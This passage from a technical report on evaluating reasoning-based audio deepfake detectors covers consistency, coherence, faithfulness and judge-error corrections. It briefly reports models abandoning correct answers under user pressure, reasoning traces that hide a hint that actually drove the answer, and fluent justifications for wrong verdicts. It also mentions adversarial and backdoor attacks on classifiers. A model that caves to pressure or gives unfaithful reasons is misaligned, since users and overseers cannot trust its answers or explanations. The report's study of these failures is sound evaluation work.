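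Kappa depends on the proportion of "fake" verdicts as well as on output consistency. An output consistency of 90% gives a kappa of 0.80 if half the verdicts are "fake" each time, but 0.44 if nine in ten are. Comparing kappa across test sets with different proportions of fakes can therefore mislead. Kappa also ignores accuracy, so a detector that gives the same wrong labels both times scores 1.

Kappa is best reported beside the raw agreement figure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports both for two language models that classified the causes of failed answers. The models chose the same cause in 84% of cases, with a kappa of 0.81. These figures imply a chance agreement of roughly 16%, so little of the agreement was due to luck.

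### Verdicts that change without an attack

A language model can give different verdicts on the same input. It normally picks each piece of text by a weighted random draw, and a setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At a temperature of zero the model should always pick the most likely piece, but *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes that this holds only in theory. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024), accuracy on 100 college mathematics questions varied over 20 identical runs, even with zero temperature, a fixed random seed and the same computing infrastructure.

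The main cause seems to be variation in server load. Willison (2025) quotes an analysis by Thinking Machines Lab, which rejects the common explanation that parallel calculations finish in an unpredictable order. Servers process requests in batches whose size depends on the load, and batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round intermediate results, a different order can give a slightly different total. This changes the output only when two continuations are almost equally likely, but a long reasoning trace has many such points, and one different word can alter everything after it.

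Outputs can vary between runs even when accuracy is stable. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) reports three runs of GPT-5, whose temperature users cannot set. The success rate was close to 96% in every run, but the number of valid test cases differed between runs for 10 of the 43 software requirements.

Researchers can measure this variation by rerunning the clean inputs with the same settings. The table adds this control to the results for the invented detector and leaves the attack figures unchanged.

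| Change from the first clean run | Clean input again | Attacked input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to wrong, out of 800 | 30 (3.75%) | 200 (25%) | 21.25 points |
| Wrong to right, out of 200 | 30 (15%) | 50 (25%) | 10 points |
| Any change, out of 1,000 | 60 (6%) | 250 (25%) | 19 points |

The two clean runs are interchangeable, so on average as many verdicts should turn wrong as turn right. The control therefore has 30 changes in each direction, and accuracy stays at 80% while 6% of the verdicts change. Of the 50 accidental corrections under attack, about 30 would probably have occurred without the attack.

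The last row needs a margin of error, which depends on how many recordings had outputs that changed in only one of the two conditions. Suppose the output changed only under attack for 215 recordings, only in the control for 25 and in both for 35. The difference is (215 − 25) / 1,000 = 19 points, with a 95% margin of about 2.8 points either way. If a study reports these counts, readers can check whether the attack changed more outputs than a second run would have.

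The control should match the attack in everything except the adversarial change. If the attack decodes a recording and saves it again, the control should do the same. A search attack also needs a control with as many queries, because each query is another chance for the verdict to change at random. If a clean verdict has a 1% chance of changing on each independent query, it will change at least once in 50 queries about 39% of the time. Classifying the final attacked input again in fresh runs would show whether a success was due to chance.

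SARA reports neither a rerun of the clean recordings nor the temperature, which leaves one of its main comparisons open to doubt. Under acoustic attacks, the average ASR across its five models is 47.4% with reasons and 33.6% without (the second average was calculated for this report). Writing reasons may well make the models more vulnerable, but a model that writes several paragraphs before its verdict also has more opportunities for random variation than one that writes a single word. Only rerunning the clean recordings in both modes would separate the two explanations.

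Experimenters can also remove the variation instead of measuring it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes software that gives repeatable output even at temperatures above zero, but runs about 34% slower on average. This makes an experiment reproducible, but a trivial change to the recording might still reverse a borderline verdict, so a control with a harmless alteration would remain useful.

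### Right every time

Repeated runs can also be the main measurement instead of a control. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) runs each task K times and calculates the share p of successful runs. Its outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks. A task that always succeeds scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. A task that always fails also scores 1, because the measure is designed to score consistency separately from success.

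This formula is a rescaled version of pairwise agreement. Two independent runs have the same outcome with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals (1 + (2p − 1)²) / 2. The rescaling sets the agreement expected from coin tosses to 0 instead of 50%. An estimate from K runs is too high by 4p(1 − p) / K on average. For example, five runs of a task with p = 0.5 would score 0.2 on average, not 0. Scores are therefore comparable only for the same K.

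For reworded instructions, Rabanser and colleagues use a different formula, accuracy after rewording divided by accuracy before it, capped at 1. They call this robustness. It can't replace a measure of consistency, because if accuracy is 90% both times, the score is 1 even if a fifth of the outcomes changed.

*Humanity's First Exam* combines repeated runs with close variants, and counts only correct answers. It has 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 families of four variants each. The variants test the same skill but may have different correct answers, so it would make no sense to check whether a model repeats its answer. Each of 18 models answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are right, the chance that four randomly chosen ones are all right is:

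pass^4 = C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five right answers out of six, pass^4 is 5 / 15, or 33%. A family's score is the product of the pass^4 values of its four questions, so it is the chance that 16 answers, four per question, are all right. A model that gets 23 of a family's 24 answers right has 95.8% accuracy on a single try but a family score of 33%.

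The five best models scored 96% to 98% on one try and averaged 85.8% on the family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest score on the family measure, 92.4%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind it on one try and 29.4 points behind on the family measure.

These scores measure more than instability. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right in some runs, and the other half came from questions it failed in all six, which a flip rate would count as stable. Refusals also counted as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score by about 4 points. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so the figures overstate how unreliable models are on everyday requests.

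More reasoning made answers more reliable, but mostly on text questions. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on visual ones. Detecting a synthetic voice also depends on perception, so longer reasoning might help little there too, but the exam contains no audio to test this.

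Very high agreement across paraphrases can be a flaw. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) examines how well models can stand in for human survey respondents. In one of its tests, people gave matching answers to paraphrased questions about 85% of the time, while one model did so about 90% of the time and eight others 100%. In a survey simulation, agreement above the human rate is an error because it removes real human variation. A deepfake detector should reach 100% on rewordings that keep the true label, but so does the constant classifier.

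### Holding an answer through a conversation

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, tested whether nine reasoning models, most of them from 2025, keep a correct answer under pressure. The models answered 700 multiple-choice questions. Whenever the first answer was right, the researchers sent eight challenges in random order, such as "Are you sure?", an insult, an appeal to majority opinion or a specific wrong answer. The table shows four of the models, with percentages calculated here from the published counts.

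| Model | Right at first, out of 700 | Right in all eight later rounds | Share of first answers kept | Share of all 700 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 664 | 317 | 47.7% | 45.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 643 | 383 | 59.6% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 578 | 545 | 94.3% | 77.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 621 | 591 | 95.2% | 84.4% |

Claude 4.5 had the highest initial accuracy of the nine models but kept the smallest share of its correct answers. It often returned to the right answer later, so its average accuracy over the eight rounds was still 86.3%. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model.

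The study also uses a position-weighted score, s₀ + s₁γ + s₂γ² + …, where each s is 1 if the answer in that round is right and 0 if it is wrong, and γ is a constant between 0 and 0.5. Because γ is below 0.5, an early failure lowers the score by more than any number of later successes can raise it. With γ = 0.4, the sequence right, wrong, wrong scores 1, while wrong, right, right scores 0.56. The score suits a user who stops after the first reply, but late failures barely affect it. Claude 4.5 scored 1.675 and GPT-5.1 scored 1.780, a small gap given that Claude 4.5 kept 48% of its correct answers and GPT-5.1 kept 94%.

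Li and colleagues note that several models were more accurate in the later rounds than at first, and suggest that the models used the extra rounds to correct errors. The comparison doesn't support this, because the later rounds include only questions that the model had already answered correctly. GPT-5.1 scored 82.6% on the initial 700 questions, and its 98.9% in the later rounds covers only the 578 it had got right. The study also used the models' default sampling settings and had no neutral follow-up, such as a plain request to repeat the answer. Some of the changes may therefore be ordinary variation between replies, although this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between Claude 4.5 and GPT-5.1.

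## Coherence and dissonance between the reasoning and the verdict

A program can calculate attack success rate and output consistency from the verdicts and the true labels. Measuring coherence also requires reading each reasoning trace and deciding which label it supports. SARA uses a language model for this, so its coherence figures depend on that model as well as on the detectors.

### How SARA scores a trace

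The judge is Qwen3-8B, a small open language model that Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. The procedure for each recording is:

1. The detector comments on the six aspects of the speech, from prosody to recording quality, and gives a verdict.
2. The judge reads the whole trace and assigns a stance to each aspect: "fake" if the comment presents evidence of a synthetic voice, "real" if it presents evidence of a human one.
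3. A program compares each stance with the verdict and records a match or a mismatch.

Three measures follow for each aspect:

- coherence = matches / all recordings
- coherence shift = coherence under attack − coherence on clean recordings
- dissonance = mismatches among wrong verdicts / all wrong verdicts

The table gives invented counts for the prosody comments on 100 synthetic recordings.

| Stance on prosody | Verdict | Clean | Under attack |
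|---|---|---|---|
| fake | fake (right) | 76 | 50 |
| real | fake (right) | 4 | 10 |
| fake | real (wrong) | 5 | 16 |
| real | real (wrong) | 15 | 24 |

Coherence is 91% on the clean recordings (76 + 15) and 74% under attack (50 + 24), so the coherence shift is −17 points. Dissonance rises from 25% (5 of 20) to 40% (16 of 40). With only two labels, a comment that contradicts a wrong verdict must support the true label. The prosody comment would therefore give an examiner a correct hint in 16 of the 40 errors under attack. With three or more labels, the comment might support a different wrong label.

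Coherence shift compares the same 100 recordings before and after the attack, whereas a change in dissonance compares 20 errors before it with 40 after, and the new errors may be of a different kind. Dissonance on clean recordings can also depend on very few errors. Qwen2-Audio correctly labelled 98.4% of the clean recordings in the British female voice, so its clean dissonance of 0% for that voice is based on only the remaining 1.6%.

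SARA's overall coherence figures match the plain mean of the six aspects. Other rules can give very different results. If four comments support "fake", two support "real" and the verdict is "fake", the mean is 67%. A majority rule would score the trace as fully coherent, and a rule that all six must match would score it as incoherent. The mean can also hide weak aspects. On clean recordings, for example, Audio Flamingo 3 had a coherence of 89.8% for prosody but 70.1% for disfluency.

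Nguyen and colleagues define coherence as entailment, meaning that the reasons support the verdict, but their procedure only checks whether both point the same way, so a weak hint scores as much as decisive evidence. The judge also has no neutral option, so it must label even a comment such as "the pace is moderate" as "fake" or "real". The researchers don't say whether they removed the concluding paragraph, which states the verdict, before the judge read the trace. If they left it in, the judge could have matched unclear comments to the verdict, which would inflate the coherence score.

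The study lists Gemma 3n's clean coherence separately for each of the three acoustic recipes, at 72.0%, 69.1% and 70.8%. Clean accuracy is the same for all three, and the researchers do not explain why coherence differs. These differences give a rough idea of the noise in the measure, so a shift of two or three points for a single model and recipe is hard to interpret.

### Other measures with similar names

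In the backdoor study *ReShift*, Dou and colleagues use "coherence" to mean how readable and logically continuous a trace is, which a language model rates from 1 to 5. The model separately rates "rationale consistency", or whether the steps agree with the final answer. That rating is closer to what this report calls coherence.

A trace's readability and consistency ratings can differ. BadToken, an earlier attack, forces a different final answer while leaving the reasoning mostly intact. On one set of image questions, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's mean readability rating from 4.32 to 3.72 and its mean consistency rating from 4.03 to 2.89. The text still read fairly well but no longer led to the answer. The share of traces with a given rating can't be worked out from the mean, because an average of 3 could come from all threes or from equal numbers of ones and fives.

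Earlier research compared a classifier's reasons with the input instead of the verdict. Chen, He and colleagues (2022), in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, studied models with two parts. One part selects words or sentences from the input as a rationale, and the other classifies the input from that selection alone. The attacks insert irrelevant or misleading text, such as "The tea looks horrible" in a favourable beer review. Two measures describe the effect on the rationale:

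- Gold rationale F1 is the overlap between the rationale and the evidence that people marked. If people mark ten words and the model selects eight, six of them the same, precision is 75% (6 / 8), recall is 60% (6 / 10) and F1, their harmonic mean, is 67%.
- Attack capture rate is the share of the inserted text that the rationale picks up. If the model selects one of the four words about the tea, the rate is 25%. The ideal is 0.

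Under the strongest attack, many of these models lost less than 10% of their performance, while models that read the whole text lost 11% to 27%. However, training rationale models on human-marked evidence increased their losses by 4 to 10 points. A model can therefore learn to select the evidence people prefer without becoming more robust.

Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, also compare the rationale with the input. Their score for text classifiers is either the share of the rationale's content words that occur in the input or the rationale's similarity to the closest input clause, whichever is higher. If four of five content words occur in the input, the rationale scores at least 0.8, whatever the verdict. The score can't detect when a copied phrase is irrelevant to the label, and it may penalise an accurate paraphrase. It would not work for a comment on a recording,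 such as "the pitch is flat", because the recording contains no such words to match, so the comment has to be compared with the sound.

### Reasons that agree with the verdict but not with the recording

A trace is factually grounded if its statements about the input are true. Coherence does not require this, so a detector that reports no breathing and answers "fake" is coherent even if breathing is clearly audible.

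SARA's published training examples show how easily a trace can be coherent. In the trace for a fake recording, the lack of filler words and pauses is "a significant red flag". In the trace for a real recording, fluent speech without fillers is described as typical of a calm speaker. Similarly, a lack of liveliness is taken as a sign of a synthesiser in one trace and of a neutral mood in the other. Each comment matches its verdict, but the observations do not separate the classes. A model trained on such examples may learn to interpret any feature of a recording as support for the label it is about to give.

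Nguyen and colleagues used 2,621 clips from two existing audio benchmarks, sorted by the six aspects, to test whether the models identify these features correctly. They asked the models about features such as pitch, pauses, accent and microphone artefacts, and compared the answers with the reference labels. The best model, Qwen2-Audio, averaged 49.4% across the aspects. On clean ASVspoof 2019 recordings, its reasons matched its verdict 86.2% of the time.

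The averages hide large differences. Before the models learned to write reasons about deepfakes, Phi-4-multimodal scored 73.4% on questions about speed and Audio Flamingo 3 only 18.5%. Afterwards, accuracy was 1.67 points lower on average, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

The test gives only indirect evidence about the traces. It uses different clips from the recordings the models judged, and a model might answer a benchmark question wrongly but still describe a deepfake correctly. The researchers also don't report the score expected from guessing. An accuracy of 49.4% would be about chance with two answer options, but well above it with four. Even so, a detector that gets half of such questions wrong can't be relied on to describe what a recording contains, however well its comments fit the verdict.

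Models with better perception were not clearly better at detection either. Across the five models, accuracy on disfluency questions correlated negatively with detection accuracy in the reasoning mode (r = −0.945, p = 0.015). But six aspects of perception were tested, and if the tests were independent, at least one result this strong would occur by chance about 9% of the time. Five models are also too few to show which aspects of perception matter.

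### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A trace is faithful if the reasons it gives are the ones that led to the verdict. Suppose an attacker adds rain sounds to a synthetic recording, the verdict changes to "real", and the trace cites natural prosody. The trace is coherent, and it may be grounded too if the prosody does sound natural. But if the rain caused the change, the trace is unfaithful because it doesn't mention the rain.

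Experiments on faithfulness also plant a known influence and check whether the reasoning mentions it. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, gave 12 open-weight models 498 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, the model switched to the hinted answer. Young then used three judges to decide whether each trace acknowledged the hint as a reason. The table shows the share that each judge counted as faithful, overall and for two of the models.

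| Judge | All models | Qwen3.5-27B | OLMo-3.1-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 text patterns | 74.4% | 97.5% | 66.5% |
| Text patterns, then a vote by three language models | 82.6% | 98.9% | 71.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.7% | 68.3% | 81.0% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the combined judge but seventh with Claude Sonnet 4, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. The choice of judge can therefore determine which of two models appears to reason more faithfully.

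The disagreement was largest for sycophancy hints, which appeal to somebody's opinion. The combined judge accepted 883 traces that Claude Sonnet 4 rejected, while the reverse happened only twice. Young attributes this to different standards, since the text patterns detect any mention of the hint, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the answer depended on it. For example, a trace might note that a professor suggested option B but argue for B on other grounds, which would meet only the weaker standard.

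Some of the gap may also come from how much of each trace the judges received. The three voting models received at most 4,000 characters. Claude Sonnet 4 received up to 8,000, with the middle removed from longer traces, according to the companion study *Lie to Me* (2026). That study uses Claude Sonnet 4's lower rates as its main results because they are more conservative. Labelling thousands of traces by hand was too expensive, so the study compares the judges only with each other, which can reveal a problem but can't show which judge is right.

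Another approach is to remove the stated reason and see whether the verdict changes. In a follow-up test for suspicious cases, Liu and Zou classify the quoted evidence alone and then the input without it. If the quotes alone produce a different label, or the label stays the same without them, the explanation is doubtful. For an audio detector, researchers could filter out the background hiss that a trace cites and run the detector again. The filter might alter other features too, so they would need a control that changes the recording equally but leaves the hiss in. SARA includes no such test, so a high coherence score in it does not show whether the reasons influenced the verdict.

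### Coherence by chance

Reasons and verdicts can match by chance, just as two unrelated sets of verdicts can. If each says "fake" 90% of the time independently, coherence is 82%. With s as the share of "fake" stances and v as the share of "fake" verdicts, the general formula is:

chance coherence = s × v + (1 − s) × (1 − v)

Cohen's kappa corrects for chance coherence in the same way that it corrects for chance agreement between two sets of verdicts. In the invented prosody example, chance coherence is 68.6% before the attack and 53.2% after it. Observed coherence falls from 91% to 74%, and kappa falls from 0.71 to 0.44, so the link between the prosody comments and the verdicts weakened even after correcting for chance.

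The correction matters for SARA because nine in ten of its training traces were for fake recordings. Suppose the clean test recordings have the same proportion of fakes, and both Qwen2-Audio's verdicts and the judge's stances are "fake" 90% of the time. The model's coherence of 86.2% is then only 4.2 points above chance, which gives a kappa of 0.23. The actual kappa could be higher or lower, because SARA doesn't report how often each stance occurs.

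An attack can shift coherence just by changing how often the reasoning and the verdict would agree by chance. Suppose a detector's comments are unrelated to its verdicts, and 90% of each are "fake" on clean recordings. Under attack, the verdicts drop to 50% "fake" while the comments stay at 90%. Coherence falls from 82% to 50%, although the comments and verdicts were unrelated from the start and kappa is 0 in both cases.

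Test sets with only one class cause a related problem. All the recordings in SARA's Kokoro voices are fake, so a perfect detector would answer "fake" every time. Its coherence would be the share of comments that argue for "fake", and kappa would again be 0, or undefined if every comment argued for "fake". Such a test can show whether the comments favour the correct label, but not whether they change when the verdict does. To test this, researchers need recordings of both classes and should publish the four counts of stance and verdict for each class.

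### Correcting for the judge's errors

A judge can miss a real match or record a match where there is none. Let c be the true coherence. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real matches that the judge records as matches, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real mismatches that it wrongly records as matches. The recorded matches are the sum of these two groups:

measured coherence = TPR × c + FPR × (1 − c)

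Solving for c gives the correction:

c = (measured coherence − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator (1978), which is also used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models as judges. A judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 10% measures a true coherence of 90% as 86.5%, which the formula corrects back to 90%. The same judge measures a true 50% as 52.5%. An imperfect judge tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones. Its false positives and false negatives cancel where the true rate equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR), which is 67% here.

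*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the relation as a straight line, which makes the effect on a coherence shift easier to see:

measured coherence = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × c

If the judge's error rates stay the same under attack, the measured shift in coherence is the true shift multiplied by TPR − FPR. A true drop of 17 points would measure as 14.5 points, so the judge would understate the damage but couldn't create a shift where none exists. If the error rates change under attack, measured coherence can shift even when true coherence doesn't. For example, if true coherence is 90% before and after the attack, a fall in TPR from 95% to 85% would lower measured coherence by 9 points.

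*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the same problem for attack success rates. When the target system writes free text, a judge has to decide whether each attack succeeded. In the example, two systems both have a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge labels 80% of each system's outputs correctly, but the measured rates are 46% and 60%. The error rates in the table follow from those figures.

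| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| TPR | 76% | 90% |
| FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it misses more successes on system A and raises more false alarms on system B, which produces a 14-point gap. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite real cases. The developers of one attack noted that their judges often mistook a harmless style of response by Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that add strings of gibberish may also provoke muddled responses that a judge wrongly counts as successes.

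Correcting each system with its own error rates gives 50% for both. If a researcher pooled the two samples and used the average TPR of 83% and FPR of 23%, the corrected rates would be 38% and 62%, widening the false gap from 14 points to 23. This happens because the formula divides by TPR − FPR (Youden's J), which magnifies any mistake in the error rates, as Fiedler (2026) explains in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. With a poor judge, the result can even have the wrong sign. In one test on biology questions, J was 0.18 for one model's answers and 0.53 for another's. Using the same error rates for both models made the one that was more accurate in biology look clearly worse.

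Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model along with the difference between models. A large difference rules out shared error rates, but a small one doesn't justify assuming them. The two systems in the table have the same J, 0.60, and using shared error rates for them still gives wrong results.

The choice of judge can have an even larger effect. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges with human labels on 596 responses to harmful requests. The last column, calculated from the published figures, is the share of responses each judge labelled harmful. It should be about 45%, the share that humans labelled harmful.

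| Judge | Precision | Recall (TPR) | Judged harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Precision is the share of positive judgements that are correct. The last three judges are small general-purpose models, and Gao did not tune their prompt, so their low recall is weak evidence about stronger judges. But high precision is not enough, because Qwen2.5-7B was nearly always right when it called a response harmful and still missed more than four in five harmful responses.

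Gao suggests multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. For the HarmBench classifier this gives 44%, close to the true rate. As Gao notes, this corrects for false positives but not for missed cases, so for Qwen2.5-7B it would give 8% again. Precision also depends on how common positive cases are. If only 10% of responses were harmful, the HarmBench classifier with the same error rates would flag 24% of them. Multiplying by the old precision would give 20%, twice the true rate, while the formula with TPR and FPR would give 10%.

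Researchers also need labels for the outputs they use the judge on. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges' accuracy varied with the attack, the attacked model and the subject, and often fell to nearly chance. Its 6,642 human labels cover only responses that another automatic judge had already classified as harmful, and people rated 78% of those harmless. This is a sample of difficult cases, so it can't provide a true positive rate for all responses. The paper still suggests that a judge's score on a standard validation set may not hold for attacked outputs.

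### How well SARA's judge was tested

Nguyen and colleagues tested their judge on 100 traces that they had labelled themselves and report a micro-averaged F1 of 95.19%. They don't give a TPR or FPR, and the F1 score can't replace them. The number of stances the judge got wrong is also unclear. Six stances in each of 100 traces make 600 decisions, and no whole number of correct decisions gives 95.19% (571 would be 95.17% and 572 would be 95.33%). The score is probably F1 for one of the two labels, which doesn't count correct decisions on the other. In that case, the judge could have got anywhere from 9 to 55 of the 600 stances wrong.

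The study also doesn't report the judge's performance separately for each detector and attack. It covers 35 combinations of the two, so 100 traces would provide fewer than three for each on average. The appendix doesn't specify which detectors wrote the 100 traces or whether any came from attacked recordings. The test could therefore miss large differences in the judge's error between detectors or attacks.

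A sample this small also contains few mismatches. If 90% of the stances on one aspect match the verdict, 100 traces contain only ten mismatches for estimating the FPR. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts one of those ten and has a TPR of 95%. By the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, a corrected coherence of 90% would have a 95% margin of about 5 points either way, even with an unlimited number of test traces. The margin for dissonance would be wider, about 9 points at a true dissonance of 40%, because more of the cases are mismatches and the estimate relies more on the FPR. Lee and colleagues recommend labelling a small pilot sample first and then choosing how many cases of each kind to add. For SARA, that would mean collecting more mismatches.

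The main results can still be tested by calculating how much judge error would be needed to produce them. This calculation assumes that the judge is equally accurate on matches and mismatches, and that true coherence is 90% with and without an attack. To produce the average drop of 14.2 points that SARA reports for acoustic attacks, the judge's accuracy would have to fall from about 95% on clean traces to 77% on attacked ones. This seems unlikely because the judge receives only text, not the noisy audio, although attacked recordings may lead to vaguer comments that are harder to classify. For the 3.9-point drop from rewording, accuracy would have to fall only to 90%, which the test on 100 traces can't rule out.

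## How the three measures come to disagree

Every output of a two-label reasoning classifier falls into one of four groups, because its reasons and its verdict can each be right or wrong. The letters in the table below stand for shares of all outputs.

| | Verdict right | Verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons support the true label | a | b |
| Reasons support the wrong label | c | d |

The measures then become:

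- accuracy = a + c
- coherence = a + d
- dissonance = b / (b + d)

With three or more labels, the verdict could be one wrong label while the reasons support another, so coherence would no longer equal a + d.

Accuracy and coherence together don't determine dissonance. Suppose two detectors, X and Y, each judge 100 recordings.

| Detector | a | b | c | d | Accuracy | Coherence | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
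| X | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| Y | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 | 50% | 80% | 0% |

Each detector gives reasons that contradict its verdict on 20 recordings. With X, all 20 of those verdicts are wrong, so an examiner who reads the reasons gets a correct hint in 20 of its 50 errors. Y's contradictions all occur on correct verdicts, so its reasons cast doubt on 20 correct verdicts and never help the examiner find an error. The reasons support the true label for 70 recordings with X and 30 with Y.

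An attack moves recordings from one group to another, and each measure responds to different moves. The table shows four of these moves, assuming that dissonance starts above 0% and below 100%.

| Effect of the attack | Move | ASR | Output consistency | Coherence | Dissonance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons and verdict both turn wrong | a to d | up | down | same | down |
| Only the verdict turns wrong | a to b | up | down | down | up |
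| Only the reasons turn wrong | a to c | same | same | down | same |
| The verdict turns wrong and now matches reasons that were already wrong | c to d | up | down | up | down |

Moves can also cancel out. If an attack moves ten recordings from a to b and ten from c to d, it reverses 20 correct verdicts but leaves coherence unchanged.

### Coherence on right and wrong verdicts

Coherence is an average over right and wrong verdicts. Let e be the error rate, b + d. Coherence on right verdicts is a / (a + c), so a equals (1 − e) times that figure. On wrong verdicts, coherence is d / (b + d), or 1 − dissonance, so d equals e × (1 − dissonance). Adding the two gives:

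coherence = (1 − e) × coherence on right verdicts + e × (1 − dissonance)

This is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80% for detector X and 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 100% = 80% for detector Y.

An attack can lower coherence just by causing more errors. Suppose a classifier's reasons match 95% of its right verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones, both before and after an attack. If the attack raises the error rate from 10% to 50%, coherence falls from 91.5% to 77.5%.

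The formula makes it possible to recover the four groups from SARA's results. Nguyen and Le (2026), in *Analyzing Reasoning Shifts in Audio Deepfake Detection under Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the SARA study, list original accuracy (OC), ASR, coherence and dissonance for each combination of model and attack. The recalculations below are this report's own and make five assumptions:

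- Every comment in a trace supports either "fake" or "real".
- The judge identified these stances correctly.
- Verdicts that were wrong before the attack stayed wrong, so accuracy under attack is OC × (1 − ASR).
- Accuracy, coherence and dissonance cover the same recordings.
- The published coherence and dissonance are plain averages over the six aspects of speech. The error rate is the same for all six, so the formula also holds for the averages.

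The assumption about wrong verdicts is more likely to hold for Nguyen and colleagues' rewording search than for noise, which may correct some errors by accident.

The table gives three cases, per 100 comments.

| Model and attack | Condition | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3n, rewording, American female voice | clean | 6 | 2 | 48 | 44 |
| | attacked | 0 | 5 | 0 | 95 |
| Phi-4-multimodal, background noise | clean | 79 | 2 | 10 | 9 |
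| | attacked | 42 | 21 | 7 | 30 |
| Granite 3.3, rewording, American female voice | clean | 83 | 0 | 15 | 2 |
| | attacked | 29 | 3 | 29 | 39 |

### Gemma 3n: coherence rises as every verdict fails

In the American female voice, the rewording attack reversed all of Gemma 3n's correct verdicts, for an attack success rate of 100%. The model's coherence rose from 50.0% to 95.3%, while dissonance barely changed, from 4.3% to 4.7%.

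The clean results explain the rise:

1. Gemma labelled 54.4% of the clean recordings correctly, so its error rate was 45.6%.
2. Dissonance was 4.3%, so 95.7% of the comments on wrongly labelled recordings supported "real". That is 43.6 of every 100 comments.
3. Coherence was 50.0%, so only 6.4 comments in 100 supported a correct verdict of "fake" (50.0 − 43.6).
4. The remaining 48.0 comments on correctly labelled recordings supported "real" and contradicted the verdict (54.4 − 6.4).
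5. In total, about 92% of the comments already supported "real" before the attack.

The attack raised the share of "real" verdicts by 54 points, to 100%, and the share of comments supporting "real" by less than 4 points, to 95%. The verdicts changed much more than the comments, and they came to agree with reasons that had been wrong before the attack.

Nguyen and Le instead interpret the result as "hallucinated consistency", meaning that the reworded sentences separated the model's reasoning from the sound and made it invent a consistent justification for the wrong answer. This describes Gemma's output after the attack well, since an examiner would read a fluent case for the wrong verdict. But the attack can't have created most of that case, because at most 13% of the comments could have changed stance. Their wording may have changed more, but these figures don't measure that.

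The conclusion also holds if SARA left out recordings that Gemma had already misjudged. Among the recordings Gemma had labelled correctly, about 88% of the comments supported "real" before the attack, compared with 95% afterwards.

Gemma's results for the other voices fit the authors' account better.

| Voice | "Real" verdicts, clean | "Real" verdicts, attacked | "Real" comments, clean | "Real" comments, attacked |
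|---|---|---|---|---|
| American female | 46% | 100% | 92% | 95% |
| American male | 14% | 78% | 38% | 74% |
| British female | 24% | 92% | 57% | 84% |
| British male | 11% | 70% | 34% | 67% |

In the last three voices, 27 to 35 more comments in every 100 supported "real" after the attack, so the reasons shifted towards the wrong label, but the verdicts shifted roughly twice as far. This may be because the search is meant to change the verdict, and a new sentence can do that without affecting the reasons.

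### Phi-4: the errors become less coherent

Background noise reversed 44.8% of Phi-4-multimodal's correct verdicts. Coherence fell from 88.4% to 72.1% and dissonance rose from 15.9% to 41.3%. The formula shows that most of the fall in coherence came from wrong verdicts:

| Coherence | Clean | Background noise |
|---|---|---|
| On right verdicts | 89% | 86% |
| On wrong verdicts | 84% | 59% |
| Error rate | 11% | 51% |

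Phi-4's higher error rate and the lower coherence of its errors reinforced each other. Overall coherence would have fallen by 1.9 points if the model had made more errors but justified them as coherently as before, and by 2.8 points if it had justified its errors less coherently without making more of them. Together, the two changes account for 14.9 points of the 16.3-point fall.

The 86% coherence on right verdicts under attack depends on the assumption that noise corrected none of Phi-4's original errors. If noise corrected all of them, the figure would be 81%. The figures for wrong verdicts come directly from the published dissonance, so they don't depend on this assumption.

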